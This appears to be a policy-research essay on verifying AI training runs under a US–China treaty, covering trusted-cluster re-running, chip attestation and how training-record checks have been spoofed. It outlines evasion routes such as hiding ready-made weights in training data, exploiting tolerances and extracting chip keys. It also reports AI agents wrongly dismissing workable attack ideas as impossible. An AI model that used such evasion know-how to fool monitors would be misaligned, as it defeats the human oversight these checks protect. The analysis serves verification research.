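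### Re-running in a trusted cluster

A state may regard the data, weights and code in a transcript as military secrets, so Shavit proposes checking the transcript in a trusted cluster, a sealed facility like the one Choi and colleagues also suggest. The developer brings its files into the cluster, where software compares them with the fingerprints handed over earlier, re-runs some segments, checks compliance with the rules and releases only the verdict.

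In Baker's version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers, and the developer controls what information leaves them. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of re-running "zero-knowledge", although its secrecy comes from physical security rather than a cryptographic proof.

Hardware is the main difficulty. Inspectors can reproduce the recorded results most closely on the same model of chip the developer used, but if a company in the developer's own country designed that chip, it may contain a hidden function that falsifies the check. Imitating the chip in software would take about 10,000 times as much computation, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. The inspectors could instead convert the code to run on chips they trust. They would then have to either tolerate numerical differences, which forgers could again exploit, or use the slower software that makes different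 chips produce identical results.

The developer's code can also be dishonest. A program might look like training but simply copy ready-made weights that the developer has hidden in the data. A re-run would then reproduce every checkpoint perfectly, even with no tolerance at all. Baker and colleagues would therefore require each update to have the form

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where g₁ to gᵢ are the gradients so far and u is a simple rule, perhaps one that fits into 10,000 characters of code. The inspectors would check the gradients with their own software. A developer could then hide a trick only in the part of the program that calculates the model's outputs and errors, which gives the inspectors less code to search. The researchers don't know which set of such restrictions would be enough to rule out spoofs.

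### Records signed by secure chips

With secure chips, inspectors might not have to re-run anything. Each chip holds a secret key and starts only with approved software. As the chip runs, that software records which code, data and weights it is using and signs the record with the key, a process called attestation. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with related features, under the name confidential computing.

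These protections are vulnerable because the chips sit in the developer's own building. Shavit notes that security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat them, and a state that extracted the key could sign any record. Most such attacks visibly damage the chip, so the plan keeps physical inspections, but an attack through software alone would leave no damage for inspectors to find.

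Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this type. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### What would survive a failure of transcripts

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each meant to provide separate evidence:

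1. security features inside the AI chips;
2. taps that record data passing between chips;
3. sensors such as power meters, combined with partial re-running of declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

The third layer depends directly on transcripts, and the researchers name proof-of-learning as an example of the re-running they mean. If forgers could pass that check with a fake transcript, the sensors would still show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were doing the declared run. None of the layers depends on zero-knowledge proofs of training, so the amount of computation those proofs require doesn't affect the plan.

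The first two layers could in principle replace the third, but they aren't ready either. The most informative taps would sit between individual chips, where the hardware would need redesigning. Taps further out would capture less, and Baker and colleagues think they may work better as a supplement to re-running than as a separate guarantee. The tap layer also needs trusted clusters, which still have to be built. Because of these overlaps, the three technical layers are not fully independent.

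The remaining layers of verification rely on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, and any of them might notice that a declaration was false. Inspectors could regularly meet staff in person, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the work.

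Baker and colleagues give no dates for any of this. They say the layers that rely on people are usable with little preparation, but they expect states to be able to evade the technical layers until much more research is done.

Scher and Thiergart do estimate development times. Their report dates from November 2024.

| Method | Uses training transcripts? | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
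| Inspecting and counting chips | No | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | No | Under 1 year |
| Registry of training transcripts | Yes | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | In part | Under 1 year |
| Recognising approved work from power use and network traffic | No | Under 2 years |
| Partial re-running in a trusted data centre | Yes | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Optional | 2 to 5 years |

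Partial re-running could be ready at any time up to late 2029, counting from the report's date. But these are estimates of how long the work takes, so the dates will slip if nobody does it. The figure for compute accounting looks optimistic, because accounting that relies on re-running can't be ready before re-running is.

The limits on data flow are the most useful fallback in the table. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that responds to users, because text needs little bandwidth. It couldn't usefully join a large training run, because it would have to exchange gradients with other groups at every step. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without needing to see any code.

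This avoids the arithmetic of compute accounting, because the chips' efficiency doesn't matter if they can't take part in a large run. But the restrictions might block permitted uses that involve images or video, and new methods of distributed training might work over slow connections. A laboratory that is still allowed to train models below the limit would also need some unrestricted chips, which inspectors would have to check in another way.

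Scher and Thiergart argue that access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who can read the code running on a cluster needs no transcript check or secure chip. Whether a state would let a rival read that code is a political question. Their plan assumes that governments want an agreement about as much as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Trials and preparations

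In the government trial that Baker and colleagues describe, the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined to run safety tests on finished models using confidential computing. The trial did not cover training, but it is relevant because some of the same chip features could sign training records. However, no participant was trying to submit a false record.

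In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, then recommended that the United States use its talks on AI with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that research is under way and calls for many more teams to build complete designs, each to verify a specific claim. One precedent it holds up as a model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments relied on the methods in a treaty.

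## Do broken schemes justify distrust of new prototypes?

Someone who doubts that inspectors could verify an AI treaty could build an argument on the failure of proof-of-learning:

1. Researchers have spoofed published schemes for verifying training.
2. The newer prototypes are schemes of the same kind.
3. Researchers keep finding breaks in schemes with this kind of history.
4. A treaty needs a scheme that holds against states.

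If all four premises are true, governments should give the prototypes little weight. This argument is a reconstruction, because the treaty skeptics quoted below raise different objections.

### What skeptics and supporters say about verification

Even if inspectors confirmed every training record, other questions about an AI pause agreed between the United States and China would remain open. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who asks what conditions would end the pause, who would judge them, and what would happen if one country thought they were satisfied and the other disagreed. He also asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and data centres in other countries.

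In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. He argues that access to American algorithms would attract China but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Verification "cannot create a bargaining range", he argues, when one side rejects how the benefits are divided.

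An article from the Council on Foreign Relations comes closer to the technical question. It calls the kind of slowdown Anthropic has discussed "an extremely complex process of AI arms control", and quotes the company's condition that each laboratory must be able to verify that the others have stopped. None of these objections depends on proof-of-learning, and Ball's and Friedman's would still apply if verification were perfect.

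Supporters of AI agreements often acknowledge gaps in verification. Wagman (2026), a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that "Perfect verification is impossible". He wants cheating to be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that states will choose to comply. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" but considers investment in it essential. MIRI's team believes that its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it today, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it. The summary of Aaron Scher's talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,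 also mentions uncertainty about whether some verification methods are feasible.

Baker and colleagues mention proof-of-learning by name, and their list of unsolved problems includes how to test for code and data designed to fool such a check. They therefore treat spoofing as a reason for more research rather than a reason to give up.

### The attacks so far

Zhang's and Fang's teams got false records past the 2021 proof-of-learning check, and Chang's team later broke a scheme based on statistical properties of the checkpoints. The list of breaks is short, but few people have tried to attack these schemes. Most of the repairs and replacements have faced only attacks that their own designers chose, so the lack of published breaks is weak evidence that they are secure.

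The successful spoofs exploited the fixed tolerance and the rule for choosing segments, both of which designers can change. The precedence assumption has held up better. Fang and colleagues write that the gaps in its theory "do not yet result in practical attacks", but they conclude that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better understanding of how deep networks learn. A skeptic can fairly cite this conclusion against any scheme that accepts a record after training and relies on forgery taking a lot of computation.

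### Which prototypes resemble proof-of-learning

SciCheck, AFTUNE and the memorization tests by Choi's team still check whether a record looks enough like honest training, and their designers support them mainly with experiments. The failure of the 2021 scheme is direct evidence about schemes like these. Their rules are better, but someone may still find a false record that satisfies them, as Zhang's team did for the 2021 scheme.

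Verde and OPEN-1B resemble proof-of-learning less, because they require exact matches. If Training Witnesses fails, the likely cause will be a stolen signing key rather than numerical noise.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training differ the most from the broken schemes because they have soundness theorems. Proof-of-learning has none, so breaking it is poor evidence about schemes that do. A skeptic of zero-knowledge proofs needs evidence from cryptography itself.

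### How often new cryptographic schemes fail

Good figures on how often new schemes are broken exist for a public competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, to find encryption and signature methods that would resist quantum computers. NIST posted 69 complete submissions in 2017. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many had known breaks by November 2023. He counts a submission as broken if attacking its smallest version takes less work than guessing the key of AES-128, a standard cipher.

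| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken but not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Researchers had demonstrated attacks on 20 of the 33 broken submissions and had estimated how much computation an attack on each of the other 13 would take. Bernstein, who helped break several of the submissions, warns that the real failure rates could be much higher because some flaws may still be undiscovered.

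The breaks became less frequent over time. In the first round, which lasted about a year, attackers broke 21 of the 69 submissions, or 30 percent. They broke another 12 of the remaining 48 over nearly five years, or about 6 percent a year. Surviving the first round was therefore a reason to trust a submission somewhat, but one in four survivors was later broken.

NIST's choices did worse than the submissions it passed over. Bernstein calculates that picking 28 of the survivors at random would give a result this bad less than one time in a hundred. That calculation treats each failure as independent, but some of the schemes were related. One attack broke four of NIST's ten failed choices and another broke two, so the ten failures came from about six separate weaknesses. Failures of training verification schemes may not be independent either, because a single fault, such as a fixed tolerance,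 can break every scheme that shares it.

Bernstein suggests that NIST may have put speed ahead of security, or that its selections attracted more attackers. If the second explanation is right, some of the schemes that received less attention may look safe only because nobody has examined them closely. Most prototypes for verifying training have not been closely examined either.

A scheme called SIKE shows how late a serious flaw can appear. It was one of the few submissions that NIST chose for a fourth round of review. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks. One took about ten minutes on a single processor core to break a version meant to be as strong as AES-128.

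The competition is an imperfect comparison because it concerned encryption and signatures, and because Bernstein counted the original submissions even when their designers later repaired them. But the submissions came with detailed specifications, and many experts were trying to break them. Bruce Schneier, who took part in two earlier NIST competitions, likens them in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* to "demolition derbies", in which participants spend years attacking one another's work. Prototypes for verifying training have been attacked much less, so there is no reason to expect them to fail less often.

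### HAWK and attacks by AI

HAWK was a candidate in a later NIST competition for signature schemes. The talk slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) note that many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, a scheme from the first competition. In May 2026, NIST kept HAWK in the competition, but its *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) drew attention to the scheme's "relatively novel security assumptions".

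Two months later, a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The expected work to recover a key for the small version, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to attack, but users would have needed keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

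The researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. A serious attack may therefore no longer require a team of specialists. This weakens the case for schemes trusted mainly because human experts have failed to break them. It also helps a state that wants to cheat, which can search for a flaw privately and keep it secret.

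Governments that want a treaty can use the same tools to attack a prototype before they rely on it. Anthropic also expects designers to use AI to build stronger schemes. Training verification is well suited to automated attack because a forger can test each false record by running the verifier. Without such a test, checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Mythos took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

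A failed attack by an AI system can be hard to interpret. In the AES work, the model at first wouldn't engage with the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. One of the agents working on HAWK dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. Liu and Sharma report that an agent failed to forge a record for Training Witnesses in eight hours. It may have failed because the system is secure or because it gave up too easily. Longer attempts with several models and different instructions would be better evidence.

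A scheme can earn trust by surviving attacks for long enough, as AES has, but no system for verifying training has a comparable record. NIST adopted AES in 2001, and hardly any other encryption method has received as much scrutiny. The new attack covers only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and requires the attacker to choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages for the victim to encrypt, which is completely impractical.

### How a scheme with a theorem can fail

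A proof of sequential work is a cryptographic proof meant to show that someone carried out a long series of steps that can't be done in parallel. It resembles a claim to have done at least a certain amount of computation, but it measures the length of the series and doesn't involve training. In 2023, Lai and Malavolta published a version designed to resist quantum computers. Their theorem is that if a certain mathematical problem takes about T consecutive steps to solve, a cheating prover needs about T steps too.

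Peikert and Tang (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, showed that the assumption was false. With enough parallel processors, the number of consecutive steps needed to solve the problem grows only with log T. They also broke an almost identical variant of the scheme, using a number of steps that grows with (log T)². If T is a billion, log₂ T is about 30 and its square is about 900. The true counts include constant factors but are still far smaller than T.

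The attack exploited the difference between what an honest prover submits and what the verifier has to accept. The honest prover starts with a list of zeros and ones. In each round, the two parties combine parts of the list using a random multiplier as large as n, a setting of the scheme, so the numbers can grow by a factor of about n each time. There are about log₂ T rounds, which means that the verifier must accept final numbers up to roughly

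n^(log₂ T)

For example, with n = 100 and T = 1,024 there are ten rounds, and the limit is about 10²⁰. Peikert and Tang found solutions that many processors can compute in parallel. These solutions use larger numbers than the honest prover's but stay within the limit. In proof-of-learning, too, the verifier had to accept some results that honest behaviour would not produce, and attackers exploited this. Lai and Malavolta's theorem was correct, but it relied on a false assumption.

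Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) gives other examples. Some theorems leave a gap between the difficulty of the underlying problem and the difficulty of attacking the scheme. Bernstein used such a gap in the encryption scheme FrodoKEM to disprove one of its official security claims. If users sent 2⁴⁰ messages to the same public key, a large but feasible attack could decrypt one of them. Software can fail even when the mathematics is sound. The reference software for ML-KEM, the encryption standard that came out of the NIST competition, needed three rounds of emergency repairs because its running time could reveal secrets. Proof systems have a further weakness, because real hash functions may not behave like the idealised ones they assume.

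It is hard to measure how much a theorem helps. Bernstein's 2023 paper cites a survey of many failures among "provably secure" schemes, but the survey has no comparable figures for schemes without proofs. The main benefit of a theorem is that critics know which assumption to attack. If a proof of training depends only on nobody being able to find two files with the same fingerprint, decades of work on hash functions are relevant to its security. If it depends on a problem that its designers have just proposed, HAWK and the 2023 proof of sequential work are reasons for caution.

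A proof system's security also depends on its hash function. Some systems use Poseidon, which is designed to be efficient inside zero-knowledge proofs. Anthropic reports that Mythos improved attacks on Poseidon, although by less than a factor of ten.

Designers can use a language such as Lean to have a computer check every step of a security proof. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* notes that machine-checked mathematics is spreading at the same time as AI attacks, but that the tools for standard cryptographic proofs are still developing. Such a check would catch a mistake in the reasoning, but it would not have shown that Lai and Malavolta's assumption was false.

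### What it means to survive an attack

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much confidence a surviving scheme deserves. Let s be the probability, before any attack, that a scheme is sound. Let b be the probability that the attackers would break it if it were unsound. If they fail, and a sound scheme always survives, the probability that the scheme is sound becomes

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

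Suppose, for illustration, that a hypothetical prototype starts with a 30 percent chance of being sound. If serious attackers would break an unsound scheme 80 percent of the time, surviving their attack raises that probability to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or 68 percent. If few people try to break it, and they would break an unsound scheme 10 percent of the time, surviving raises the probability to only 32 percent.

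| Starting probability that the scheme is sound | After a weak attack (b = 10%) | After a serious attack (b = 80%) | After two independent serious attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% | 74% |
| 30% | 32% | 68% | 91% |
| 60% | 63% | 88% | 97% |

The history of broken schemes should lower the starting probability considerably for a new scheme that relies on a tolerance and experiments, and much less for a zero-knowledge proof. A skeptic who starts at 10 percent should still move to 36 percent after one serious attack fails. The figures in the last column are correct only if the second team would find flaws the first had missed. Two teams that tried the same methods would provide little more evidence than one.

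Supporters of verification can make the opposite mistake by treating a working demonstration as evidence of security. Proof-of-learning worked well in its own demonstrations and was later broken. In a demonstration, the verifier accepts an honest prover's record, which would happen whether or not a dishonest prover could also produce a record that passed. Someone who gave a scheme a 30 percent chance of being sound before the demonstration therefore has no reason to change that estimate afterwards.

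Demonstrations provide evidence of completeness and show how much computation a scheme requires. OPEN-1B showed that people with ordinary computers can exactly reproduce training steps from a large cluster. Such results help support Amodo's statement that verifying rules on AI development "is possible", because a scheme that honest developers can't use is worthless. But someone has to try to cheat a scheme to find out whether a dishonest developer could pass.

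### How much certainty a treaty needs

The skeptic's fourth premise, that the attacker may be a state, is correct. A state can hire experts, use more computation than the original training took, and tamper with its own machines. Public attacks on a prototype are good evidence of how it would hold up under a treaty only if the attackers have similar advantages.

But a treaty can deter cheating without a scheme that catches every cheat. Suppose that a state would gain G if its cheating went unnoticed and lose L if the inspectors caught it. If p is the chance of being caught, and the state weighs only these two outcomes, cheating stops being worthwhile when

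p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it hopes to gain from cheating, a detection rate above 20 percent is enough to deter it. If it hopes to gain nine times what it would lose, inspectors need to catch more than 90 percent of cheating. A state that believes secret AI development would give it a lasting military advantage might be in the second position. Detection also has to come early enough for other states to respond.

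Other evidence can make up for a weak transcript check. For example, if the check catches half of all cheats and separate sources catch 40 percent, together they catch 70 percent, provided they fail independently. If the state has secretly broken the transcript check, the total falls to 40 percent. Whether the treaty still deters the state then depends on G and L.

In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. They also report that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. If this is right, a state would gain relatively little by hiding a data centre, but it would still have a strong reason to lie about what its declared data centres were doing. Inspectors would therefore need reliable training records or some other way to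 check that work.

Some rules would be hard to enforce even with a perfect training record. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions, finds that detailed rules for AI-enabled mobile devices, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. A state might sign an agreement about large data centres but refuse to let inspectors examine its weapons.

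A broken check can also be worse than no check, because it gives inspectors false confidence. Bernstein recommends that people who adopt new encryption methods keep using an older one alongside them, so that an attacker has to break both. Training records would give inspectors the same benefit only if inspectors did not let a valid record override other evidence. If they had evidence of a secret run from power meters or whistleblowers, they should keep investigating even if the record passed every test.

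False accusations matter as well. If inspectors examined 1,000 honest records a year and wrongly rejected 1 percent of them, they would make ten false accusations. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, as happens in nuclear inspections. States are more likely to accept such a rule if they know that honest records will pass. Large demonstrations are most useful for showing that they will.

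### Features that should change a prototype's weight

Someone judging a new prototype can ask about four features before looking at how well its demonstration went.

| Feature | More weight | Less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | The attacker has the true training record, physical access to the machines and more computation than the original run used | The attacker is a thief who gives up when forgery takes as much work as training |
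| Soundness theorem | It covers the exact claim and version in use, and its assumptions have survived years of attack | It relies on a new assumption or covers only a slower, idealised version |
| Outside attack | Paid teams have full access to the software and publish what they tried | The designers chose all the attacks |
| Tests at scale | The models, clusters and number formats resemble those the treaty would cover | The models are small, or the designers calculated the running time from separate parts |

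The threat model determines how to read the other three rows. A theorem or a failed attack that concerns only model thieves gives little assurance to an arms inspector. Organizers of a spoofing prize should therefore give attackers the true intermediate checkpoints and more computation than honest training used.

Tests at scale can reveal problems that small experiments miss. Large runs use many machines, have more hardware faults and often use less precise arithmetic, and each of these can make honest records harder to reproduce. If designers respond by loosening the tolerance, they need to repeat the attacks, because a scheme that was secure at the old tolerance may not be secure at the new one.

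Outside attacks would cost little compared with the equipment. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of Plan A's verification hardware at a few billion dollars. At the price of the HAWK attack, a hundred attempts by AI would cost about $10 million, plus the salaries of the people running them. IFP recommends that CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, lead prize competitions for AI verification. It also recommends shared hardware for testing and a fully verifiable data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest a NIST contest and attempts by companies and intelligence agencies to defeat the proposed schemes.

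A competition that announced only its winners would omit the evidence from failed attempts. If no team managed to spoof a prototype, governments would need to know how many had tried, what access they had and how much computation they had used.
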